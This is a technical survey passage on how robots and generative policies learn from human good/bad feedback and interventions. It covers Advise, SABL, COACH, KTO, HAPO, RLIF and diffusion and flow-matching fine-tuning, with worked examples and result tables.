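Reusing stored feedback makes sense only if the teacher would still give the same answer. In the virtual-dog experiment, people judged the same step differently depending on how well the dog had been doing, so a "good" from the third minute may be out of date by the tenth. Knox and Stone had expected teachers to raise their standards, so they chose models that new feedback can gradually overwrite. This lets the predictions follow the teacher's changing standards, but the models still treat each answer as an absolute score for the action.

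### Advise: counting right and wrong

Another approach is to treat feedback as evidence about which action is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm called Advise that needs only one number about the teacher, the probability $C$ that an answer is correct. If $d$ is the number of "good" answers an action has received minus the number of "bad" ones, the probability that the action is right is

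$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}$$

Suppose the teacher is correct 80% of the time. A "good" is four times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. Two of them make the action 16 times as likely to be right as wrong, which gives a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. One "good" and one "bad" cancel out and leave the probability at 0.5. The formula doesn't turn praise into a numerical reward, so the learner has no total to increase by walking in circles.

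This formula considers each action separately, which allows several to be right. If only one can be right, evidence against one action counts in favour of the others, and the probability of action $a$ becomes proportional to

$$C^{d_a}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} d_j}$$

Advise multiplies the result by what the learner has learned from the task's ordinary rewards. In the mug example, the robot's starting probabilities (handle 0.20, rim 0.50, body 0.30) can stand in for what it has learned. With $C = 0.8$, one "good" for the handle raises it to 0.50. One "bad" for the rim lowers the rim to 0.20 and raises the handle to 0.32 and the body to 0.48, so the body stays ahead of the handle because it started with a higher probability.

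Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program as the teacher so that they could control how often it answered and how often it was wrong. They compared Advise with three methods that convert feedback into rewards or bonuses, and scored each method by its improvement over a learner without a teacher, which scores zero. When the teacher always answered and was always correct, Advise scored highest, with 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. The next-best method scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher answered after half the moves and was correct 80% of the time, Advise still scored highest in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but scored lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

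Advise's main practical advantage was that it needed less tuning. The other methods had settings that depended on the size of the game, and they stopped helping in a larger version of Frogger. Advise kept working with the same setting, but it needs a reasonable estimate of $C$. When the true value was 0.8 and the estimate was 0.55, it gained almost nothing from the feedback. Overestimating $C$ helped in these games, but it can make a mistake hard to correct when feedback is rare. With $C$ set to 0.99, a single accidental "bad" cuts the estimated probability that an action is right from 50% to 1%.

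Using a simulated teacher also avoided two problems that arise with people. Its feedback always referred to the latest action, because Griffith and colleagues left credit assignment for later work. Its mistakes were also random, whereas a person who misunderstands a task may make the same mistake every time, which would lead the formula to assign a higher and higher probability to the wrong answer.

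### SABL: what silence means

When a teacher doesn't respond, TAMER leaves its model unchanged, because the person may have looked away or may be satisfied. Advise also learns nothing from a missing answer. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, showed that this wastes information. They classified people in their studies by when they gave explicit feedback:

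| Teaching strategy | People |
|---|---|
| Usually rewards right actions and usually punishes wrong ones | 93 |
| Usually rewards right actions and usually stays silent after wrong ones | 125 |
| Usually stays silent after right actions and usually punishes wrong ones | 6 |
| Usually stays silent after both | 3 |

More than half of the people mostly used praise. When one of them says nothing after a rim grasp, the silence probably means "bad".

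SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) makes this precise. Let $\mu^+$ be the probability that the teacher stays silent after an action that seems right, $\mu^-$ the same probability for one that seems wrong, and $\epsilon$ the chance that the teacher misjudges an action. Then

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{right}) = (1-\epsilon)\mu^+ + \epsilon\mu^-$$
$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong}) = \epsilon\mu^+ + (1-\epsilon)\mu^-$$

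A teacher might stay silent after 10% of the grasps that seem right and 90% of those that seem wrong, and misjudge one grasp in ten. The probability of silence is then 0.18 after a right grasp and 0.82 after a wrong one. If the handle, rim and body are equally likely targets at first, silence after a rim grasp lowers the probability that the rim is the target from 33% to 10%. If the teacher were equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong grasps, that probability would remain at 33%.

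An extended version, I-SABL, infers during training which kind of teacher the robot has. In some situations, explicit feedback soon makes the right action clear. I-SABL can then use those situations to estimate whether the teacher tended to stay silent after right actions or wrong ones.

In the user studies, people used a keyboard to reward or punish an animated dog that had to chase rats away from a cornfield. The rats appeared at 12 places, and the dog could run in four directions. The first study compared SABL, set to treat silence as uninformative, with two algorithms that added up feedback as numbers. One ignored silence, much like TAMER, and the other counted it as a reward of zero. The dog learned the right response to all 12 places in 53% of sessions with SABL, against 17% and 19% with the other two. Most of this improvement came from treating "good" and "bad" as evidence rather than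 amounts, since this version of SABL didn't interpret silence.

The second study, mainly with amateur dog trainers, tested whether interpreting silence helps. I-SABL learned the full task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Loftin and colleagues think SABL did worse than in the first study because dog trainers rely more on praise, so their silences carried information that SABL ignored. Only 71 of the 126 people in the first study and 26 of the 43 in the second finished training at least one dog, so the results may over-represent patient teachers. The method assumes a teacher sticks to one strategy. People who hold back feedback to let a robot explore, as some of Hilpert and colleagues' participants did, would mislead it.

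### COACH: feedback in place of the advantage

Advise and SABL are both designed to find a fixed set of right actions. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for teachers whose standards change as the robot improves. It is based on the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the policy does on average.

The derivation is short for a single choice such as where to grasp a mug. Let $\theta$ be the adjustable numbers in the policy. The average value of the robot's behaviour is $J = \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)$. To improve it, the algorithm should change $\theta$ in the direction in which $J$ rises fastest, which is its gradient:

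$$\nabla J = \sum_a Q(a)\,\nabla\pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$$

The second form follows because $\nabla\log\pi(a) = \nabla\pi(a)/\pi(a)$. It is useful because it is an average over the actions the robot samples, so the robot can estimate it by acting. The probabilities always sum to one, which means that their gradients sum to zero. Subtracting the same number from every $Q(a)$ therefore doesn't change the result. Subtracting the average value $V$ turns each $Q(a)$ into the advantage $A(a)$, which gives

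$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]$$

Standard actor-critic algorithms train a second model, the critic, to estimate the advantage. COACH uses the teacher's feedback $f$ in its place, so each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla\log\pi(a)$$

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this procedure converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The same argument works for tasks with many steps, by averaging over the situations the robot encounters. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists a formal guarantee for COACH but none for Deep TAMER or Advise. The condition for this guarantee is hard to meet, because the teacher would have to know the robot's policy to calculate the advantage. In practice, teachers estimate the advantage by watching the robot.

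### One press, three grasps

The mug shows what a single update does. Suppose the robot holds one preference number $\theta_a$ for each grasp and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

For this policy, $\nabla\log\pi(a)$ is $1-\pi(a)$ for the grasp the robot tried and $-\pi(b)$ for every other grasp $b$. With a step size of 1, "good" ($f = +1$) after a handle grasp adds 0.8 to the handle's preference, and subtracts 0.5 from the rim's and 0.3 from the body's. "Bad" ($f = -1$) after a rim grasp subtracts 0.5 from the rim's preference, and adds 0.2 to the handle's and 0.3 to the body's. The probabilities become:

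| | Handle | Rim | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After "good" for the handle | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| After "bad" for the rim | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

"Good" more than doubles the chance of a handle grasp. "Bad" lowers the chance of a rim grasp by a little over a third, and most of the lost probability goes to the body, because the teacher hasn't indicated which grasp would have been right. The probability of a body grasp rises by about 42% and that of a handle grasp by 28%, whereas Advise increases both by the same factor.

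Suppose the robot tries the body next and the teacher says "bad" again. The probability of the handle rises to 0.33, but that of the rim also goes back up to 0.43, even though the teacher has already rejected it. After two criticisms, the handle is still less likely than after a single "good".

Criticism can still steer the robot correctly in the long run. If the teacher says "good" to every handle grasp and "bad" to the others, the average update from the starting policy adds 0.32 to the handle's preference and subtracts 0.20 from the rim's and 0.12 from the body's. But each press is a noisy sample of that average, and a person can supply only so many presses. Generous teachers create the same sort of noise. Adding an equal amount of praise to every grasp leaves the average update unchanged, but each update then pushes the robot harder towards whatever it tried.

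### Teaching the TurtleBot

On a moving robot, COACH also has to deal with delay. It does so with an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that fades over time. At every step, the algorithm shrinks the trace by a factor $\lambda$ and adds the gradient for the action taken $d$ steps ago. The teacher's feedback then acts on the whole trace:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla\log\pi(a_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

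MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. A co-author trained it by sending +1, −1 or +4 with a Nintendo Wii controller. For ordinary feedback, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For the +4 reward, $\lambda$ was 0.9999, so the share took almost four minutes to halve. The teacher could therefore judge what the robot had just done or reward the longer series of actions that led up to it.

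The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time to check that the training had worked. Three were reactions to a pink ball: following it, backing away from it when it was near and turning away when it was far, and keeping it at a middle distance. The fourth was to travel back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. The fifth was to go to the cylinder, which the teacher taught using a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, then followed it to the cylinder and received +4 on arrival. Afterwards it went to the cylinder without the ball.

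TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the other two. It couldn't learn from being lured with the ball, because its credit window covered only the last 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. It also tended to forget, which MacGlashan and colleagues traced to the way it treats feedback as a score. They demonstrated this with a robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay with a burst of rewards, which added up to a large number, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed, but after the teacher rewarded this once, it drove off.

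Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. If the teacher then gives +1 for staying, TAMER treats 1 as the value of staying and lowers its prediction. If the prediction falls below 3, TAMER chooses to drive forward instead. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. A teacher who gradually praises less, as people do, can therefore undo TAMER's learning but not COACH's.

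The unlearning case is convincing because it follows directly from the two update rules. The comparison on the five behaviours is much weaker evidence. The only teacher had helped design COACH and used strategies that suit it, and the robot ran a variant that changes the action preferences directly instead of following the gradient of the policy. COACH also has a weakness of its own, since it reinforces a poor grasp if someone says "good" merely to be encouraging.

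### Old ideas in newer systems

The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* describes later work that combines evaluative feedback with corrections. For instance, a person can use evaluative feedback to remove bad examples before they enter the training data.

TAMER's central idea, a model that predicts the teacher's feedback, is still in use. While a person is watching, GUIDE (2024) uses their live scores between −1 and +1 as rewards. It also trains a model on those scores to supply the rewards after the person leaves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined the scores 50 people had given GUIDE in three simulated games and found that the same person often rated similar behaviour very differently. They attribute this to standards that shift during training, although their plots of scores against behaviour don't distinguish shifting standards from inattention.

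Their solution is to compare scores only when the person gave them close together. Ten consecutive scores cover five seconds and yield 45 pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher score counts as better, but scores that differ by less than 5% of the full range count as a tie. A 0.3 that meant "well done" early on is therefore never compared with a 0.3 that meant "disappointing" later. Models trained on these pairs guided further learning better than models fitted directly to the scores, provided that the person's feedback was good. Combining the models of many people worked even when some of them gave poor feedback. Like COACH, the approach treats feedback as relative, but it keeps the separate model of the teacher that COACH left out.

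The problems of assigning credit and interpreting silence also arise in systems that learn from interventions. A person supervising a robot car may take over only after it has been drifting for several seconds, because they were distracted or hoped it would recover. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) shows that learning from late takeovers works worse than learning from prompt ones, because a late correction shows the robot how to avoid hitting a tree once it has left the road, but not how to stay on the road.

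A fixed window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds would be useless here. Zhu and colleagues learn a cost for every action from the timing of the takeovers. They assume that people take over when the errors within a recent window add up to more than they will tolerate, and that people can say afterwards roughly how tolerant they were. If one supervisor took over during a stretch of driving, and an equally tolerant or stricter one did not take over during another, the first stretch must have contained more error. Many such comparisons show which actions tend to lead to takeovers and which only happened to occur near them. As in SABL, the absence of a response is informative, to a degree that depends on the person.

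The robot then learns to avoid undesirable actions in every situation and to imitate what the person did after taking over. This avoids the problem with "bad" in the mug example, because someone who takes the controls also demonstrates a better action. In simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid, the method reduced crashes without making the robot worse at its task. The only signals were takeovers, so the results don't show that the method would work with a "bad" button.

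The founding algorithms, TAMER and COACH, are harder to apply to generative policies. TAMER picks the best action by comparing its predictions for every possible action, which is easy with four directions but impossible with all the 50-step movements a robot arm could make. COACH uses only the action the robot sampled, but it requires $\nabla\log\pi(a)$, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that action more likely. This is easy to compute for a softmax over three grasps but hard for diffusion and flow policies, because even finding the probability of a single movement takes a lot of computation.

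## How can a yes or no change the probabilities of a large generative model?

When a robot has three grasps to choose from, a "good" or "bad" changes three numbers. In a VLA, it has to change some of the billions of parameters that the robot also uses for other tasks, so feedback about mug rims could make the robot worse at opening drawers. Methods for large models therefore make approved behaviour more likely, or disapproved behaviour less likely, while limiting how far the policy can move. They usually do this by keeping it close to the reference policy, which is the policy before the update.

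### Copying only what the teacher approved

In the simplest method, the robot makes many attempts. The algorithm discards those the teacher disapproved of, without training the network to avoid them, and trains it on the rest as if they were demonstrations. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes this as repeated filtered fine-tuning (fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works). The method keeps the original loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so it works with any generative policy.

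But it wastes most of the teacher's answers, because only a fifth of the robot's first attempts at the mug are handle grasps and the answers to the rest go unused. If a session contains no handle grasp, the robot learns nothing from it.

Robots that learn from takeovers often waste information by ignoring the actions that made the teacher step in. DAgger, a standard method, adds only the teacher's corrections to the training data and imitates them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* that this makes policies overfit to the teacher's exact movements and depend on expensive, high-quality corrections.

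### A target close to the old policy

To use disapproval as well, the algorithm needs to know how far each probability should move. Suppose each action $a$ has a reward $r(a)$, such as 1 for "good" and 0 otherwise. The algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and grows as the two policies become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference.

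Since $r(a) = \beta \log e^{r(a)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}$$

Now define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Then $J(\pi)$ equals $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. (Here $\pi^*$ means this target, not the behaviour the teacher has in mind.) It multiplies each old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

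For the mug, with a reward of 1 for the handle and 0 for the others, the target is:

| | Handle | Rim | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Target with β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Target with β = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Target with β = 0.1 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The rim stays five-thirds as likely as the body throughout, because the feedback did not distinguish between them. Criticism also preserves the ratio between the other grasps. If the teacher's only answer is "bad" for the rim, with a reward of −1 and β = 1, the rim falls to 0.27, while the handle and body rise to 0.29 and 0.44, still in a ratio of two to three. Praising every grasp equally changes nothing, since the extra factor cancels in the rescaling. As β approaches zero, the target keeps only the approved grasps, in their old proportions. Copying approved attempts is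 therefore the extreme case with no pull towards the reference policy.

No value of β helps with a grasp that the reference policy never makes, because its probability of zero stays zero.

### The reward implied by a policy

The formula also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every action, so the log ratio of new to old probability is enough to rank the actions by reward. With β = 1, the log ratio is log(0.405/0.20), or 0.70, for the handle and −0.30 for both the rim and the body. The gap of 1 equals the difference between their rewards.

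This log ratio, called the *implicit reward*, measures how much an update has favoured or disfavoured an action. An algorithm can therefore train the policy directly on the teacher's labels, without a separate reward model. It raises the implicit reward of approved actions and lowers that of disapproved ones.

### Why "bad" needs a limit

An implicit reward has no lower limit. The logarithm of a probability is −0.7 at one half, −4.6 at one in a hundred and −13.8 at one in a million, so a loss that decreases as the implicit reward falls can always decrease further. For the softmax policy from the previous section, the downward push on the rim's preference is $1-\pi(\text{rim})$, which grows from 0.5 towards 1 as the rim grasp becomes rarer.

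COACH largely avoids this problem because it learns only from what the robot is doing now, and a robot that has stopped grasping the rim gets no more criticism for it. But an algorithm that trains repeatedly on stored feedback keeps lowering the probability of a grasp that the robot has already given up. This does little harm with three separate numbers, but in a large network each unnecessary update also changes parameters that other behaviour depends on.

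Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, measured the damage on a real two-armed robot with a flow-matching VLA. A person watched the robot pack cosmetics and stepped in when it was about to fail. The robot then rewound to a point before the mistake, and the person demonstrated the right movement from there. The rewound stretch counted as bad and the demonstration as good, so the labels came from interventions and not from spoken or button feedback. The researchers trained the policy with five different losses and tested each version with objects in familiar and unfamiliar starting positions:

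| What the loss did | Success, familiar positions | Success, unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated good actions only | 90% | 75% |
| Pushed good and bad apart, without restraint | 13% | 5% |
| Pushed them apart without restraint, and imitated good actions | 87% | 70% |
| Pushed them apart with restraint | 88% | 81% |
| Pushed them apart with restraint, and imitated good actions | 94% | 91% |

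The unrestrained loss was plain DPO, which learns from pairs of a good and a bad action and depends only on the gap between their implicit rewards. Good actions kept the higher implicit reward throughout training, but both rewards fell, and the one for good actions dropped to around −100. The policy became less likely to produce either the good or the bad actions, and more likely to produce movements that nobody had judged.

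Adding disapproval to imitation also made performance slightly worse unless the loss included a penalty for moving either implicit reward far from zero. With that penalty, disapproval improved performance and helped most in unfamiliar positions, where success rose from 75% to 91%.

### Learning from unpaired answers

A teacher who watches one attempt and says "good" is judging that attempt on its own. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed a loss function for such feedback in *KTO*. They based it on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and respond less to each further gain or loss.

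Let $r_\theta(a) = \log\,[\pi_\theta(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)]$ be the implicit reward of an action under the policy in training, and let $z_0$ be the KL divergence between that policy and the reference policy. The value of an example is

$$v(a) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(a)-z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is "good"}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(a))\big) & \text{if the label is "bad"}\end{cases}$$

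where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count. Training minimises the average of $\lambda - v$, where $\lambda$ is the weight for that example's label. Here β controls how soon the curve flattens out.

The derivative shows how hard each example pushes. With $u = \beta(r_\theta(a)-z_0)$, the update is

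$$\pm\,\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)$$

with a plus for "good" and a minus for "bad". At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so $u$ is zero and the push has a strength of $\lambda\beta/4$. This is COACH's update with a smaller step. The two methods differ later on. Once repeated criticism has brought $u$ down to −5, the push is about 38 times weaker than at the start, so an action that is already unlikely has little further effect on the network.

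The reference point $z_0$ discourages crude changes. If training raises the probability of an approved output by shifting the whole policy, $z_0$ rises too and cancels some of the gain. The network does better by learning what distinguishes approved outputs from the rest.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They split each comparison into one good and one bad example, and KTO matched or beat DPO on the same data. To check whether KTO depended on the pairs, they discarded up to 90% of the good examples for a 7-billion-parameter model and gave the rest more weight. KTO still outperformed DPO. It also did so when they kept only one answer per prompt, which left no pairs and reduced the data by 72%.

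They also replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line, so that the push never weakened. The score on a set of hard reasoning problems fell from 52.6% to 6.1%, while the score on a general-knowledge test barely changed (58.6% to 57.3%), so this kind of damage can be easy to miss. A version without the reference policy still scored 51.6% on the reasoning problems after retuning, though it lost six points on school mathematics. In these experiments, making the push level off mattered more than comparing the policy with the reference policy.

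### One attempt per situation

Comparisons are easy to collect from a language model because it can answer the same question twice. A robot that has knocked over a mug can't go back and try another grasp. To get pairs of attempts from the same starting point, Wu and colleagues had the person restore the scene by hand, guided by an image of the earlier moment in a virtual-reality headset. This is feasible with pens and boxes, but not with spilled coffee. A loss that accepts single labelled examples doesn't require these pairs.

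*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to VLAs that predict action tokens. These are the easiest generative policies to train this way, because their action probabilities are easy to calculate. In the paper's method, HAPO, a person watches the robot and takes over with a 3D mouse when it runs into trouble. The software labels the 10 steps before the takeover as bad and all other steps as good, including the person's corrections.

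Nobody judges individual actions in HAPO, which treats the absence of a takeover as approval. Its fixed window of 10 steps is also a weakness. The researchers recorded their real-world demonstrations at 20 actions per second, so the window lasts half a second. If a supervisor waits several seconds before taking over, as in the driving problem studied by Zhu and colleagues, HAPO would label most of the bad driving as good.

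HAPO also changes KTO's weights, because tokens are a poor measure of distance. When a network predicts the wrong token, the loss depends only on the probability it gave the right one. It makes no difference whether the wrong token would put the gripper a millimetre away or at the other end of the table. HAPO therefore converts the tokens back into movements and measures the error $l_i$ between the model's action and the recorded one. It divides this by the total error in the batch, the group of examples in one update, to get a share $w_i$, and sets

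$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w_i}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w_i}$$

where $\beta_D$ and $\beta_U$ are adjustable settings. A good example counts more when the model is far from reproducing it, and a bad example counts more when the model is close to repeating it.

In simulation, the researchers first trained OpenVLA on 300 demonstrations for four tasks. They then collected 50 attempts with interventions per task and compared several ways of learning from them:

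| Method | Coffee | Stack three blocks | Three-piece assembly | Square onto peg | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 46% | 44% | 28% | 40.5% |
| DAgger | 42% | 50% | 36% | 28% | 39.0% |
| DPO | 52% | 46% | 28% | 22% | 37.0% |
| KTO | 48% | 52% | 46% | 32% | 43.5% |
| HAPO | 60% | 54% | 46% | 32% | 48.0% |

(The four KTO results actually average 44.5%.) Imitating the corrections didn't help on average. DPO did worse than no training, probably because the researchers had no real pairs and made the bad actions by adding random noise to the model's predictions. HAPO improved on the base model in every task, but its advantage over plain KTO comes almost entirely from the coffee task, so the evidence for the reweighting is weaker than it looks from the means.

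On a real robot that had to fit a square piece onto a stick, training on 20 attempts with interventions raised success from 65% to 85%. That is a rise from 13 to 17 successes in 20 trials, which could easily be due to chance. With the same policies, success also rose from 25% to 55% when the stick was moved, from 10% to 30% with a different tablecloth, and from 25% to 55% with a stick of another colour. Across all four conditions, the base model succeeded in 25 of 80 trials and HAPO in 45 of 80, which is much stronger evidence of an improvement.

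Staying close to the reference policy also helped the robot keep its old skills. In another simulated test, Xia and colleagues trained models on changed versions of three tasks, then retested them on the originals. Average success on the originals fell from 39.3% to 30.7% with DAgger, stayed at 39.3% with KTO and rose to 45.3% with HAPO. They tested only models that predict tokens, including the π0-FAST version of π0, and left diffusion policies for later work.

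### Penalising what leads to a takeover

HAPO gives all 10 steps the same label. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead penalises only the last step before an intervention, giving it a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. Reinforcement learning then works out which earlier steps led to the penalty by learning a value for each action, adding up later rewards discounted by how far off they are. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that always leads to the penalised step five steps later has a value of −0.9⁵, or about −0.59. An equally early action that had nothing to do with the intervention can keep a value near zero, because in other attempts it led to no penalty.

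RLIF assumes only that people are more likely to step in when the robot is acting badly, so their corrections can be poor. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to imitate the driver learns to brake at the last moment, while a car trained to avoid takeovers can learn to stay out of that situation. The corrections still enter the training data, but the robot learns from them as experience instead of copying them.

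On simulated control tasks, with programs acting as the teachers, RLIF performed on average two to three times as well as the best versions of DAgger, and its advantage grew as the teachers' corrections got worse. In the real-robot experiments, which included an insertion task, a person supervised with a 3D mouse. The method can't learn anything useful from takeovers that come at random.

RLIF's learner was also much smaller than a VLA. Xia and colleagues chose a KTO-style loss partly because they think reinforcement learning from interventions is too unstable for models as large as VLAs, and that reliable value estimates are too hard to learn. HAPO needs no value estimates, but it relies on a guess about when the mistake began.

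### The probability of a movement made from noise

Everything so far except the *FlowPRO* experiment relies on knowing how likely the policy was to choose an action. A diffusion policy makes this hard to calculate because many different paths through the denoising steps can end in the same movement. If $x_T$ is the starting noise and $x_0 = a$ the finished movement, then

$$\pi(a) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

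The integral covers every possible noisy version of the movement at every step, which is far too many to add up.

Each factor is simple, however. In a standard diffusion sampler, the network predicts a mean, and the sampler adds random noise of known size $\sigma_t$. Black and colleagues' method, DDPO, treats each denoising step as a decision of its own, with the reward arriving after the last one. The gradient is then

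$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\Big]$$

This is the same kind of update as COACH's, with one term for each denoising step. It doesn't require the movement's total probability, because averaging over the paths the model took gives the right direction.

Suppose that at one step the network predicts a mean of 2.0 for a gripper coordinate, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the sampled value is 2.3. The derivative of the log probability with respect to the mean is (2.3 − 2.0)/0.5², or 1.2. With a step size of 0.1, "good" moves the mean to 2.12, closer to the sampled value, and "bad" moves it to 1.88. The update adjusts the mean this way for every coordinate at every step, and DDPO limits how far the policy can move from the one that produced the samples.

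Black and colleagues tested DDPO on image models, with rewards such as small file size or a high score from a program trained on people's ratings of images. DDPO worked better than giving highly rated images more weight in ordinary training. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023) introduced D3PO, which replaces these rewards with live human choices. The model makes two images from the same starting noise, and a person picks one. The preferred image gets +1 and the other gets −1. The algorithm applies these labels to every denoising step, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference.

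A robot adds another layer because it runs the whole denoising process each time it chooses a movement. *REFINE-DP* (2026) handles this with DPPO, a robot version of the same idea, to fine-tune a humanoid's diffusion policy by trial and error in simulation. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) also combines the two layers into one decision process, to learn from comparisons.

This makes credit assignment harder. If an attempt takes 20 movements with 10 denoising steps each, one "bad" at the end applies to 200 decisions. *DIA* (2026), which learns from task rewards rather than human answers, addresses part of this problem by estimating a separate advantage for the denoising steps. It reports better results than earlier methods on four sets of robot tasks.

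### Good and bad for flow policies

Flow matching has no random steps to treat as decisions, because once the robot has drawn its starting noise, the path to the finished movement is fixed. Recent methods work around this in different ways, mostly using labels from simulators or interventions.

One option is to use the training loss as a stand-in for probability. If the network accurately predicts the velocities that lead from noise to a certain movement, the policy probably produces that movement often. Wu and colleagues therefore define the implicit reward of an action as

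$$r_\theta(a) = \frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\text{ref}}(a) - \ell_\theta(a)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the average squared error of the predicted velocities under the reference policy or the current one. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the change in the same error to estimate the ratio of new to old probability. Both are approximations. Black and colleagues make a similar point about diffusion, where the training loss only bounds the true log probability.

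The approximation works well enough on real robots. After three rounds of interventions, Wu and colleagues' method succeeded on 92% to 99% of attempts at four two-armed tasks, such as putting the cap on a pen and plugging in a USB connector, compared with 80% to 88% for DAgger. Each result covers three training runs with 100 attempts each, so this is much stronger evidence than a 20-trial comparison. Part of the difference comes from giving the newest corrections extra weight in training, rather than from using the bad actions. With the same weighting, DAgger reached 85% to 93%, and Wu and colleagues' method was still 4 to 9 points better on each task. It also beat a method that gives the policy the good and bad labels as an extra input, by 2 to 7 points.

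Another option does without probabilities altogether. *DiffusionNFT* (2025), which concerns image generation, builds good and bad labels into the ordinary training loss. For a good sample, the network learns to predict the velocity that leads to it, as in imitation. For a bad sample, the loss uses the mirror image of the network's prediction, reflected around the old model's velocity:

$$v^- = 2v_{\text{old}} - v_\theta$$

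Suppose the old velocity is 2 and a failed sample has a velocity of 3. Training moves $v^-$ towards 3, so $v_\theta$ moves towards 1, the same distance on the other side of the old value. A setting in the full method makes this reflected step larger or smaller. *CreFlow* (2026), which applies the method to a model that generates robot videos, describes the old model as an anchor. The reflected target is a finite distance away, so each failure calls for a limited change, whereas a log probability can be pushed down without limit.

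The opposite of a failed movement may be just as bad, but the method still works because the pushes add up over many samples. If a share $p$ of the samples succeed, with average velocities $u^+$ for successes and $u^-$ for failures, the loss is lowest at

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + 2p(1-p)\,(u^+ - u^-)$$

The policy therefore shifts probability from actions that failed towards actions that worked. This shift is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when they all fail, so a robot that never succeeds learns nothing this way.

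*π-StepNFT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to VLAs. It adds noise to the flow steps so that the robot tries a wider range of movements, and records each small step from one noisy version of a movement to the next. The loss compares two candidate velocities, one on each side of the old velocity. It favours the candidate that better predicts the recorded step if the attempt succeeded, and the other candidate if the attempt failed. A penalty for moving far from the old velocity keeps the updates small.

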